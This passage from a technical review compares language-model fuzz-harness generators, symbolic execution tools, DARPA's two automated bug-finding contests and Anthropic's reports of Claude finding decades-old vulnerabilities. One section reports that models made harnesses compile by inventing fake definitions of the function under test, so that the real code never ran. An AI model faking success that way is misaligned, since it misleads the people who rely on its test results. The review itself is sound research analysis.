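Google thought that the bug had probably existed for two decades and that no existing human-written harness could have exposed it. OpenSSL's advisory suggests that this is because, in every relevant protocol its developers know of, the sender either names a standard curve or describes one in an encoding that cannot represent the problematic polynomials. Certificates use the same encoding, so a fuzzer that mutates certificates would not trigger the bug. Finding it required a harness that reaches the low-level functions by another route and lets the fuzzer choose the polynomial.

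The same facts limit the damage the bug can do. An attacker would need an application that accepts curve descriptions in an exotic format, and OpenSSL considers it unlikely that one exists. It rated the bug low severity and did not issue new releases for it. New harnesses of this kind can reach code that older ones could not, but attackers may also have trouble reaching it.

SC Media's article says that none of the 26 bugs could have been discovered without the new harnesses, but Google claimed this only about the OpenSSL bug. The cJSON case mentioned earlier is different, because the faulty function already had a human-written harness when a generated one exposed an out-of-bounds read there.

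The generated harness did not find all of cJSON's bugs. *Re: 33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON* (Funk, 2026), a July 2026 message to a security mailing list, quoted a researcher who had found 33 security issues in the library. The researcher had used a mix of AI, manual fuzzing and manual review, so the total gives little indication of how much each contributed.

### Harness generators without language models

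Any programmer who knew the OpenSSL functions could have written a harness for them, so it is unclear whether the result came from using a model or simply from someone finally writing another harness.

Programs that write harnesses are older than useful language models. *FUDGE* (Babić, Bucur and colleagues, 2019) describes a generator built by Google that extracts code from programs that already use a library and turns it into candidate harnesses. Running these harnesses had led to over 150 bug fixes. *FuzzGen* (2020) reports 17 previously unpatched vulnerabilities from harnesses it generated for seven libraries in Debian and Android. Their average coverage was higher than that of manually written harnesses.

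*HOPPER* (2023) needs no example programs. It connects the library to an interpreter and mutates whole sequences of library calls as the input. By running these sequences, it learns which calls depend on one another and which arguments they accept. On 11 libraries, it beat manually crafted fuzzers in coverage and bugs found, and it found 25 new bugs that the other tools in the comparison could not.

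Comparing FUDGE's 150 fixes with OSS-Fuzz-Gen's 30 bugs unfairly favors FUDGE, which appeared when OSS-Fuzz was three years old and much more code was still untested. FUDGE's total also includes ordinary bugs. The older generators still show that automatic harness writing was finding bugs before language models were used for it.

The model's main contribution may be to save labour. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzAgent*, found that people took an average of 8 hours to prepare a new library for one earlier model-based generator and 12 hours for another. Their system needs only the source code. Without human help, it builds the library, collects starting inputs, writes a dictionary and harnesses, and runs the fuzzer, at an average model cost of $3.17 per library.

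The two standards from the Heartbleed case give different counts for OSS-Fuzz-Gen. By November 2024, the model had added 26 vulnerabilities to those found by fuzzing as people had set it up. It added none to what fuzzing could have found if people had set it up differently, since a fuzzer found all 26. The first comparison seems more useful for judging what happened, because nobody had written those harnesses in eight years of OSS-Fuzz, but we need the second to judge what fuzzers are capable of.

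### What the newer generators reach

A harness can call the right function and still prevent the fuzzer from reaching most of its code. Lyu and colleagues give an example from zlib, a compression library. A generated harness opens a data stream and calls `deflate`, the compression function. It compiles, runs and reaches its target, so it passes the usual checks. But the code in `deflate` that handles an optional file header runs only if the program has already called `deflateSetHeader`. The harness never makes that call, so the fuzzer can't reach this code by changing the input bytes.

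FuzzAgent looks for such gaps by tracing low coverage from whole modules down to single branches. It then identifies which library calls could change the condition blocking a branch and rewrites the harness to make those calls in a valid order. In 24-hour runs on 20 C and C++ libraries, it covered 45.1 percent more branches than OSS-Fuzz's harnesses and nearly three times as many as OSS-Fuzz-Gen. It also found 102 new bugs, 90 of which maintainers have acknowledged or fixed.

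Results are less impressive when the model writes a harness for a function that already has one. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, took 100 good human-written harnesses from OSS-Fuzz and had their system, QuartetFuzz, write new ones for the same functions. In ten-minute runs from an empty corpus, both sets covered 17.7 percent of lines on average. OSS-Fuzz-Gen averaged 10.8 percent and produced a working harness in only 64 of the 100 cases. FuzzAgent's lead over OSS-Fuzz therefore probably comes from testing more functions, in more combinations, rather than from better harnesses for functions people had already covered.

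In 17 of the 100 cases, QuartetFuzz's harness covered clearly more lines than the human-written one. Seven of these harnesses went on to use the parsed data, while the human-written harness stopped after parsing. Four others let the fuzzer vary the library's options. Google thought these kinds of variation had hidden the cJSON bug.

Models have more trouble when they can't see the source code. In *LibLMFuzz*, Hardgrove and Hastings (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash four compiled libraries and a disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions. The model produced a harness that compiled for each of the 558 functions they considered suitable for fuzzing. It made 1,601 attempts, and 75.5 percent passed a ten-second test run.

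However, the pair did not measure branch coverage and reported no bugs, and their own example shows that a passing harness may test very little. `cJSON_Print` takes the address of a JSON structure and converts the structure to text. Nothing in the compiled library indicated this, so the model treated the argument as a plain 64-bit number and filled it with eight bytes from the fuzzer. The fuzzer could then vary only the address, but the function needs a valid structure at that address to do anything interesting.

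### Wrong harnesses and false crashes

A model can get a harness to compile by inventing function definitions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, found such definitions in more than 10 of 56 generated harnesses. If a harness contains its own fake version of the function under test, it can appear to call its target while the real code never runs. The team added a check for made-up definitions, better tools for looking up code, and a way to tell harness errors from build errors. With three attempts per function, their system then succeeded on 87 percent of C targets and 81 percent of C++ targets, and found 15 new vulnerabilities in 11 projects.

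The opposite failure is a harness that crashes because of its own mistake. Lyu and colleagues describe one for libaom, a video library. The harness let the fuzzer choose between two image formats, I420 and I444, but always allocated memory for I420, which stores colour at lower resolution. For an image of width *w* and height *h*, the two colour buffers had the following sizes:

| Format | Bytes the encoder expects in each colour buffer | Bytes the harness allocated |
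|---|---|---|
| I420 | *w* × *h* / 4 | *w* × *h* / 4 |
| I444 | *w* × *h* | *w* × *h* / 4 |

Whenever the fuzzer chose I444, the encoder read past the end of a buffer. AddressSanitizer reported an overflow several calls deep inside the library, which looked like a genuine library bug. PromeFuzz, the earlier model-based generator that wrote the harness, classified it as one. The overflow was real, but the harness caused it.

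Such mistakes can far outnumber the real findings. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, 0.32 percent of the bugs PromeFuzz reported were real. FuzzAgent inspects the values in memory at the time of a crash before assigning a cause, and 102 of its 128 candidate bugs were real. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in OSS-Fuzz-Gen.

Maintainers bear much of the cost. When Sheng and colleagues offered AI-generated harnesses and bug reports to 50 OSS-Fuzz projects, 58 percent never answered. Among those who did, the main concern was false reports, which they knew from earlier automated tools. QuartetFuzz therefore checks four things before fuzzing begins:

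- The harness has no bugs of its own, such as memory leaks or data left over from the previous run.
- It calls the library in a valid order, with valid arguments.
- It uses the library's public functions, so that a crash is one that a real program could suffer.
- It tests code that handles untrusted data in potentially unsafe ways.

In the system that Sheng and colleagues describe, the model writes inputs designed to break its own harness. The system's harnesses produced 81 crashes on 23 projects. It attributed 44 of them to errors in the harnesses, which it fixed, and reported the other 37, along with five bugs found in reruns with better starting inputs. Maintainers have confirmed or fixed 29 of these 42 reports, rejected two, and not yet reviewed 11. The 4.8 percent false-report rate that Sheng and colleagues give counts only the two rejections, and leaves out the 44 crashes filtered out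 earlier, which were more than half of the original 81.

Harnesses written by people contain the same mistakes. Sheng and colleagues ran their first two checks on 586 harnesses already in use on OSS-Fuzz and found faults in 53 (9 percent), of which maintainers confirmed 45. One harness for libyaml, which reads and writes configuration files, covered 14 times as much code after the repair. Another had called OpenSSL's functions in the wrong order, and correcting the order exposed the 25-year-old cipher bug mentioned earlier.

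### KLEECopilot: marking where KLEE should look

Because of path explosion, KLEE must repeatedly choose which unfinished path to continue. One of its built-in strategies, random-path, picks one at random. Chen and colleagues built KLEECopilot, which chooses based on a language model's assessment of the code.

The model reads the program one function at a time, with numbered lines and the relevant global definitions. It marks lines where values from the input might cause memory errors or integer overflows, and it has instructions to ignore logging and simple error handling. KLEECopilot then builds a map of all the possible jumps in the program and applies these rules:

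1. Prefer the path with the fewest jumps left to the nearest mark, and remove a mark once a path reaches it.
2. Leave loops that contain no marks, but stay in loops that do.
3. Otherwise prefer deeper paths.
4. Choose at random if a long stretch of execution has covered nothing new.

A wrong mark wastes some computing time but does not create a false report, because KLEE must still produce an input and a sanitizer must detect a fault when the program runs on it. The researchers checked 92 marked functions by hand and judged 59 of the markings relevant.

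The researchers compared KLEECopilot with 13 other strategies on 11 programs, including curl and GNU make, with ten hours per run and five repetitions. After removing duplicates, they counted 87 violations for KLEECopilot, only six more than for random-path, which found at least seven that KLEECopilot missed. Most of the 87 were minor. The researchers reported 18 to developers, who confirmed 12 and fixed nine. They classed the remaining 75 of the 87 as undefined behaviour, which includes many overflows without security consequences.

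To test whether the model's judgement mattered, the researchers kept the search rules and replaced the marks. They also removed the loop rule and tried other models:

| Search strategy | Distinct violations |
|---|---|
| KLEECopilot, marks from DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 87 |
| KLEE's random-path | 81 |
| KLEECopilot, random marks | 61 |
| KLEECopilot, marks from the static analysers CodeQL, Infer or Semgrep | 60 with each |
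| KLEECopilot, no marks | 60 |
| KLEECopilot, DeepSeek marks but no loop rule | 58 |
| KLEECopilot, marks from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 54 |

With DeepSeek's marks, KLEECopilot found 87 violations, six more than plain KLEE's random-path search, which uses no marks. With random, static-analysis or no marks, KLEECopilot found 26 or 27 fewer violations than with DeepSeek's, and about 20 fewer than random-path. Its search rules evidently make KLEE less effective unless the marks are good. DeepSeek's marks therefore matter a great deal within this design, but most of their benefit is in making up for that loss.

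Four of the seven models tested led to exactly 87 violations, and the other three led to between 54 and 60. Perhaps one group of violations turns up together or not at all, in which case the gap may depend on a few places in the code. Model size did not explain the difference, since a DeepSeek model with a fifth as many parameters did equally well.

One of the missed bugs shows a drawback of steering. NASM, a program that translates assembly language, can read options from a file and may keep a pointer to an option after freeing the memory that holds it. The bug occurs only when the option-reading function calls itself indirectly. The model had marked nothing in that region, so KLEECopilot did not steer toward it, while a simple strategy that always continues the newest path found the bug. The study used only KLEE strategies as baselines, so it does not show whether a fuzzer would have found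 any of the 87 bugs.

### SAILOR: writing harnesses for KLEE

Shafiuzzaman and colleagues use the model for the other hard part of symbolic execution, writing the harness. Their system, SAILOR, divides the work between four tools. The buffer overflow they describe in the linker of GNU Binutils, which OSS-Fuzz leaves out of its build, shows how these fit together:

1. The static analyser CodeQL searches the source code for suspicious patterns. In the linker, it flagged a line that copies a given number of bytes into a buffer without checking that they fit.
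2. GPT-5 reads the surrounding code and writes a harness. It created the linker's internal data structures by hand, with a 16-byte buffer, and left the number of bytes to copy as an unknown. It also replaced unrelated code with simple stand-ins. Compiler errors and KLEE's reports of how far it got go back to the model, which has up to 60 turns.
3. KLEE and its solver look for values that cause a memory error. Here they chose a length of 17.
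4. SAILOR runs the unmodified library with those values and AddressSanitizer, and counts the bug as confirmed if the library's own code crashes.

On ten projects with 6.8 million lines of code, CodeQL produced 87,385 findings. KLEE triggered errors for 1,345 of them, and the final step confirmed 421 crashes at 379 distinct places. The researchers ran several alternatives on the same projects:

| Set-up | Distinct confirmed crashes |
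|---|---|
| KLEE with human-written harnesses | 0 |
| KLEE with harnesses GPT-5 wrote without feedback | 0 |
| GPT-5 judging CodeQL's findings | 2 |
| GPT-5 reading each source file | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, with access to the whole project | 12 |
| SAILOR without static analysis | 31 |
| SAILOR | 379 |

The first row is a rare test of symbolic execution on harnesses that people wrote for fuzzing. Of its 86 harnesses, 76 came from OSS-Fuzz. But 53 of the 86 failed to compile for KLEE, and each run lasted at most five minutes, so the zero reflects the difficulty of reusing the harnesses more than the ability of the method.

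The figure of 379 should be treated with more caution than the table suggests. In the Binutils example, the harness created a 16-byte buffer and constrained the length to be greater than 16. In normal use the linker sets both values, and if it always keeps them consistent, no input file can cause the overflow. The final step does not rule this out, because it keeps the structures that the model built. The libaom harness had the same kind of mismatch. The Binutils function is also internal to the linker, so the harness would fail QuartetFuzz's third check unless someone could reproduce the crash through a public function.

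In this example, CodeQL flagged the copy on line 2699, but AddressSanitizer stopped the final run at an invalid read on line 2286. The researchers report no confirmations from maintainers and are withholding crash details until the affected projects have received them. For 251 of the 421 crashes, a fuzzer reproduced the failure when given the solver's values as starting inputs, but this doesn't show that a fuzzer would have found those values by itself. Until maintainers respond, 379 is better read as a count of suspicious places that crash under some artificial conditions.

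SAILOR confirmed nothing in curl, OpenSSL or SQLite, although they used 37 percent of the 2.29 billion tokens (units of text) that the model processed. None of the OpenSSL harnesses compiled. In curl, the model could not complete the sequence of calls that sets up a session, and in SQLite, the solver's values did not form a valid database. The Claude agent had five confirmed crashes in OpenSSL and one in SQLite, but none in curl. It chose inputs for their meaning, such as a negative length for a function that handles RSA encryption. For these crashes, too, someone would have to check whether a real program ever makes such a call.

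## DARPA's two contests: automated bug finding in 2016 and in 2025

When a tool reports new bugs in real software, nobody knows how many it missed. Contests with planted bugs avoid this problem because the organisers know most of the bugs in the programs. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has held two such contests for fully automatic systems. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016, and its systems relied on fuzzing and symbolic execution. The AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025, and all seven finalists also used language models. Researchers have run plain fuzzers on programs from both contests, which gives each contest a baseline.

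### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams registered for the earlier contest. According to DARPA, their machines had 24 hours in the qualifying round to work on 131 programs, and together they fixed all 590 flaws the organisers knew about. Seven teams went on to the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016.

Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that DARPA sent every system in the final the same compiled programs, without source code. Each system had to find flaws, write exploits for them, and repair the programs without breaking them or slowing them down much. DARPA then passed the repaired programs to the other teams, whose systems could look for ways around the repairs. An exploit earned points if it worked against the versions the opponents were running. The official record, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, shows 96 rounds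 in just over nine hours.

The programs were custom-made, and *cb-multios*, a later collection of them, describes them as complex enough to approximate real software. They ran on DECREE, a stripped-down relative of Linux. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) notes that DECREE had no threads, no shared memory and only seven system calls (requests a program can make to the operating system). This made symbolic execution much easier, because the executor needs a model of each system call, and Linux has more than 300.

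ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, built the winning system, Mayhem, and received $2 million (DARPA, 2016). In ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, one of its developers calls the symbolic executor the core of the system. Brumley, a co-founder, writes that the team learned during the contest not to look for a single best technique. Mayhem ran a fuzzer alongside the symbolic executor, and each built on the other's results.

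Fuzzing found 67 percent of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33 percent, but these figures show only which technique finally reached each bug. The fuzzer would have found fewer on its own, because the symbolic executor often got into a promising part of a program first and the fuzzer then found the bug there.

Mayhem also worked on real software. Brumley reports that in an earlier study it spent about five minutes on each of 37,391 Debian programs and found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each. Only about 250 of the resulting exploits would have given an attacker a command shell. After winning the contest, Mayhem played against 14 human teams and finished last, though it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days.

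### Driller: fuzzing with and without a solver

*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) measured what symbolic execution adds to fuzzing on the contest's programs. Driller runs AFL and switches to a concolic executor whenever AFL stops finding new paths.

The team used 126 of the 131 qualifying programs, leaving out five that consisted of several communicating parts. AFL ran on each program for up to 24 hours with four processor cores.

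| Set-up | Programs crashed, of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| AFL and symbolic execution, run separately | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

Symbolic execution alone crashed only three programs that AFL did not. Driller crashed those three and six more that neither method could crash by itself. AFL had become stuck on 41 programs, and the solver produced new inputs for only 13 of them, nine of which then crashed.

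One of the programs models an electrical circuit. It begins by reading a 32-bit number, which must be either 13980 or 809110, and AFL got stuck there after reaching only 58 blocks. Driller's solver supplied both numbers, and then the values for another check. AFL then reached 271 more blocks in the code that analyses a circuit before getting stuck again. After the solver's third turn, AFL reached 74 more, including the code that adds components to the circuit. Driller crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours.

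Across the 13 programs where the solver helped, AFL found 28 percent of the covered edges before the solver first ran. The solver's own inputs added 15 percent, and AFL found the other 57 percent by mutating those inputs. Counting only what each part found directly would understate the solver's contribution, as it would with Mayhem.

Driller also had 64 extra cores for concolic execution, shared among all the programs. Giving those cores to AFL would hardly have helped it guess a 32-bit number. AFL had only the compiled programs, so it could not have the compiler split each comparison into single-byte comparisons. With source code, a modern fuzzer might pass some of these checks on its own, so the solver would add less.

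### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran its second contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) review it in *SoK*, using the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' database. Many of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the contest, and others worked for the organisers.

Seven of the 42 entrants got through the semifinal in August 2024. DARPA (2024) reports that systems in that round found 22 planted vulnerabilities. They also found a real bug in SQLite, which led Google's team to try Big Sleep on SQLite.

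The final lasted about 143 hours, and teams could not help their systems during that time. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers drew 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects in C and Java, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and hid 63 vulnerabilities in the challenges. Some challenges covered a whole codebase, and others covered a single code change. Every scored challenge came with fuzzing harnesses.

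A system could earn up to two points for an input that proved a vulnerability and up to six for a patch. It could also earn up to one point for judging a warning from a static analyser, and up to seven for correctly linking its findings about the same bug. It lost points for wrong links. Rewards fell by as much as half over time, and systems with many wrong submissions lost part of their score.

The finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues later reported 25 of these, in ten projects.

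DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof, patch, assessment or set of linked findings. Total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, so there were about 2,360 tasks. Zhang and colleagues count only about 600 submissions after removing duplicates. The 2,360 tasks therefore probably include repeated proofs of the same bug, of which one team alone produced more than 1,200.

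Dividing the total instead by the 72 distinct vulnerabilities in DARPA's count gives about $5,000 each. The total also paid for patches and for seven teams searching for the same bugs.

### How Atlantis and Buttercup divided the work

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with a system named Atlantis. It ran three bug finders at once, which *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes: one for C, one for Java and one for both. They combined several ways of searching:

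- **Fuzzing.** Several fuzzers ran in parallel and shared their inputs. Some steered towards chosen parts of the code.
- **Help for the fuzzers.** Language models wrote starting inputs, dictionaries and descriptions of input formats. When a fuzzer got stuck at a branch, a model tried to write an input that would pass it.
- **Direct search.** Models and static analysers listed suspicious places. An agent looked for an input that reached one of them, and another agent tried to make that input trigger the bug. Failed attempts went to the fuzzers as new starting inputs.
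- **Concolic execution.** Atlantis had an engine for C and another for Java. No other finalist used this method.

When *OSS-CRS*'s developers adapted Atlantis for general use, they removed the concolic engines, which they called auxiliary components, from the two bug finders that handle Java. They evidently thought the system could do without these engines, but they did not report how many bugs the engines had found.

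Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, came second with a simpler design. Its developers used models only where conventional tools fell short and avoided expensive reasoning models. Buttercup ran standard OSS-Fuzz fuzzers with starting inputs from a model, and an agent wrote bug-triggering inputs directly. It scored 219 points and spent $39,600, while Atlantis scored 393 points and spent $103,300. Trail of Bits (2025) points out that the top two teams spent the most on language models.

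These scores are weak evidence of which techniques work best, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability. Buttercup scored few points after the third of the contest's seven phases. The most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge from that phase, whose compiled harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space.

The contest's logs do not show which component found each bug, because the organisers designed them for scoring and live monitoring. No one has rerun the finalists' systems with one component removed at a time either.

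### A plain fuzzer on the planted bugs

Zhang and colleagues did, however, test how far fuzzing could get without a language model. They ran a fuzzer from Atlantis on the harnesses that could reach the planted bugs, giving each harness 16 cores for up to six hours. They repeated this three times and counted a bug as found if any run found it.

| Planted vulnerabilities | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
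| Found by the plain fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the finalists | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The finalists found 54 vulnerabilities in total, so the fuzzer must also have found 32 of these, and the finalists must have missed two that the fuzzer found. The finalists' systems found the other 22, about 41 percent of their total, beyond what plain fuzzing found. These additions made up only a fifth of the planted bugs in C but well over half in Java.

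Java was harder for the fuzzer because the inputs had stricter formats and the starting inputs that came with the harnesses were poorer. Many of the planted bugs also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

Fifteen of the 22 bugs were in challenges about a code change, where a model could read the changed lines and work out an input to trigger the bug. Others could be reached only after the program had transformed the input, for example by zlib decompression. A random edit to compressed data usually makes it invalid. The finalists' models mostly wrote Python scripts to generate inputs, and a script can build the content it needs and then compress it.

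Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this advantage, though only by inference. Three teams had little more than basic fuzzing and language models, and each found several bugs that the plain fuzzer missed. Two systems also had fuzzers that steered towards chosen code, but they found no bugs that the others missed in the challenges about code changes.

The experiment gave the fuzzer an advantage by running it only on harnesses that led to a planted bug, while the finalists had to divide their machines among many harnesses and challenges. But six hours is short compared with years of fuzzing on OSS-Fuzz, and Zhang and colleagues note that a longer run, another fuzzer or better starting inputs might have found more. The figure of 22 also combines the finds of all the finalists, and no single team found more than 16 of them.

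Finalists missed many easier bugs because of engineering mistakes. One bug in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, crashes the program only on the second run, so systems discarded valid proofs if they tested an input only once. Another, in the video decoder dav1d, required a sanitizer for arithmetic overflow, and only Buttercup handled it correctly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system reliably combining plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

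### FuzzingBrain V2

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth-placed team's new version of its system, which uses Claude models released after the final. A model first divides the code by what it does, such as reading one part of an image file, and agents examine the functions one at a time. They write a short description of each possible bug, and another agent rejects the descriptions that are clearly wrong.

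For each remaining suspected bug, an agent writes Python code that generates test inputs. A targeted fuzzer runs these inputs and mutates the ones that fail while the agent prepares its next attempt. In the background, a general fuzzer explores the program from starting inputs written by a model.

FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 2025 contest's 40 C vulnerabilities, including nine of the 12 that the researchers classed as hard. Running it on the whole set cost $1,786, or about $50 per bug found. Atlantis had found 29 of the 40 during the contest. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found 26 with up to two hours of human guidance per challenge.

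Its 36 finds include the two C bugs, both in curl, that neither the finalists nor the plain fuzzer had found. Triggering one of them requires an input that contains a correctly encrypted message. The agent found the encryption key in the source code, wrote the encryption routine itself, and reached the bug after 108 rounds of trial and error.

These results come from easier conditions than the contest's. The researchers told the system which harness and sanitizer to use for each bug, while the finalists had to try many combinations. The researchers had also taken part in the contest, so they could study its bugs while building the new version. Zalewski raised the same problem about rediscovering Heartbleed.

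The researchers also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed:

| Configuration | Found, of 40 | Hard ones, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36 | 9 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 | 8 |
| Without tools that show which code an input ran | 28 | 1 |
| Without the targeted fuzzer | 19 | 0 |

In the full system, the background fuzzer found 21 of the 36 bugs and the targeted fuzzer found 15. Removing the background fuzzer reduced the total by only one, so the targeted fuzzer could find nearly all of those 21 bugs too. However, the average time per find rose from 12 to 24 minutes in challenges about a code change.

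The configuration without the targeted fuzzer comes closest to fuzzing alone, but it is a poor baseline because its starting inputs still came from a model, and those inputs could make a large difference. In the full system, the background fuzzer took one minute to find a bug in mongoose, a small web server library, and two minutes to find one in curl. The plain fuzzer missed both in three runs of up to six hours.

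Even so, 19 is far below the 30 that Zhang and colleagues' plain fuzzer found among the same 40 bugs, so it is better to compare FuzzingBrain V2's 36 with 30. Zhang and colleagues list three of the four bugs that FuzzingBrain V2 missed among those their fuzzer could find. FuzzingBrain V2 must then have found nine or ten bugs that the fuzzer missed, and together they found at least 39 of the 40.

Sheng and colleagues also ran the system on real software, with a budget of about $200 per project. It found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects, including six in OpenPrinting's CUPS, a printing system. Maintainers had confirmed 26 of the 41 and fixed 23. (The paper's abstract gives 29 vulnerabilities in 12 projects, all fixed.) The researchers took the projects from OSS-Fuzz or adapted them to its format, so some may not have had years of fuzzing beforehand.

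### Planted and natural bugs

We know how many bugs were planted, so we can count how many each method missed. But the same proportions may not hold for natural bugs.

The contest selected bugs that a fuzzer could in principle find. Every scored bug had a harness that led to it and a way to detect it, and the organisers excluded five challenges that had no harness. In real projects, bugs often survive solely because no harness leads to them, as with the OpenSSL and SQLite bugs described earlier.

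The planted bugs had also never been exposed to fuzzing. In a project that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years, the bugs that fuzzers find easily are mostly gone. The fuzzer found three quarters of the planted C bugs, but it would probably find a smaller share of the bugs that remain in such projects.

The organisers also made most of the bugs in Wireshark, systemd and the proxy program shadowsocks easy to find, because they wanted to test patching and the ability to recognise duplicates. These three projects contain 21 of the 40 C bugs, so the fuzzer's share could have been much lower with a different mix. Other choices probably helped the language models. Nearly half of the planted bugs were in challenges that pointed to a particular code change, and a few were obvious backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking games.

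The unplanted bugs avoid these problems, but nobody knows how many there were. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzing runs do not provide a baseline for them, because each run stopped once it had found all the planted bugs in its harness. Sheng and colleagues did not run a fuzzing comparison for their 41 bugs.

They do explain why fuzzers had missed one of them, in a library that converts text between Unicode formats. The existing harness called a function that always creates a large enough output buffer. The bug was in a "safe" variant that lets the caller choose the buffer size. FuzzingBrain V2 wrote a harness that supplied very small buffers and confirmed the overflow within 12 minutes. An ordinary fuzzer might have found the bug as quickly if someone had written that harness.

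### Comparing 2016 with 2025

By coincidence, plain fuzzing had the same 54 percent success rate in both experiments, crashing 68 of 126 programs in Driller's and finding 34 of 63 vulnerabilities in Zhang and colleagues'. Both used up to 96 core-hours per run. The Driller team counted any crash in a program as a success, whereas the later experiment looked for particular bugs and combined three runs. The older programs were small, custom-made and available only in compiled form. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's report on its system, calls the 2016 contest "a proof-of-concept on a contrived computer architecture".

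The contest scores are even less comparable, because points in 2016 depended on how well opponents had repaired their programs, while points in 2025 depended heavily on patches, speed and accuracy.

A fairer comparison is the gain over plain fuzzing within each contest. In Driller's experiment, adding a solver raised the number of crashed programs from 68 to 77, a gain of 13 percent. In 2025, the finalists added 22 vulnerabilities to the fuzzer's 34, a gain of 65 percent. However, Driller was a single system, while the 2025 figure combines the results of several teams. The best team added 16, or 47 percent. Most of the 2025 gain also came from Java programs, which the 2016 contest did not include.

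## Old bugs in FFmpeg, OpenBSD and Ghostscript that earlier testing had missed

Some of the bugs in two reports that Anthropic published in 2026 had survived in open-source software for decades, unlike bugs planted for a contest. Anthropic's language models found them by reading code and running experiments. A bug's age suggests that fuzzers could not have found it, but only if they had been testing the code that contains it with suitable inputs.

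### Ghostscript and the 500 vulnerabilities of February 2026

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. They gave the model a virtual machine containing a project's latest source code, ordinary programming utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, with no instructions on how to use them. They looked only for memory corruption, because crashes and AddressSanitizer make it easy to confirm. Claude removed duplicates and ranked the crashes, and human researchers checked each bug before reporting it. The results reflect what a model and a fuzzer can do together, since Claude could run the fuzzers itself.

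One of the bugs was in Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude fuzzed the program and then tried reading through the code, but found nothing significant. It then searched the commit history and found an earlier security fix. After working out what the fix had changed, it looked for other calls to the same function and found one that still had the problem. It confirmed the bug by building a file that crashed Ghostscript.

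This is variant analysis, as in Big Sleep's SQLite search. Coverage feedback gives a fuzzer no comparable clue. However, Carlini and colleagues do not say how long Claude fuzzed Ghostscript or what harness it used, so Claude's failed attempt is weak evidence about what a longer or better-prepared campaign would have found.

The report describes two other bugs in detail. One is in OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, which joined several strings without checking that the result would fit in the buffer. Existing fuzzers had rarely run that code because many conditions must hold before the program reaches it.

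The other bug was in CGIF, a library for GIF images, which relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. GIF compression builds a table of sequences it has already seen. When the table is full, the compressor adds a code to clear it, and the output can then become longer than the input and overflow the buffer. Tests could run every line and branch of CGIF without filling the table in the way this bug requires.

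Anthropic did not say how many of the 500 bugs existing harnesses could reach, and it assigned the severity ratings itself. Two weeks after the report, Malcolm looked up the three bugs in public records (*OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). Each had a fix, but none seemed to have a CVE number, and only CGIF's fix had appeared in a release.

### FFmpeg: a slice number that matches the marker

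Anthropic published its second report on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it made available only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a 16-year-old bug that the model found in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video format.

H.264 divides each frame into macroblocks of 16 × 16 pixels and groups them into slices. When the decoder smooths the edges between macroblocks, it sometimes has to check whether a neighbouring macroblock belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every macroblock. It first fills the table, including some padding around the frame, with a marker that means "this position belongs to no slice".

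The table's entries have 16 bits, and FFmpeg makes the marker by setting all of them to 1, which gives 65,535. But the slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit, so a slice can have that number too:

| Current slice number | Padding entry | Decoder's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,535 | Different slice (correct) |
| 7 | 65,535 | Different slice (correct) |
| 65,534 | 65,535 | Different slice (correct) |
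| 65,535 | 65,535 | Same slice (wrong) |

Slice numbering starts at 0, so the collision requires a frame with 65,536 slices. The decoder then treats a macroblock outside the frame as a real neighbour and writes outside its buffer.

The marker dates from 2003, but the mistake became a vulnerability only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the bug critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds and they think it would be hard to exploit.

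### Why five million runs of the line did not trigger the bug

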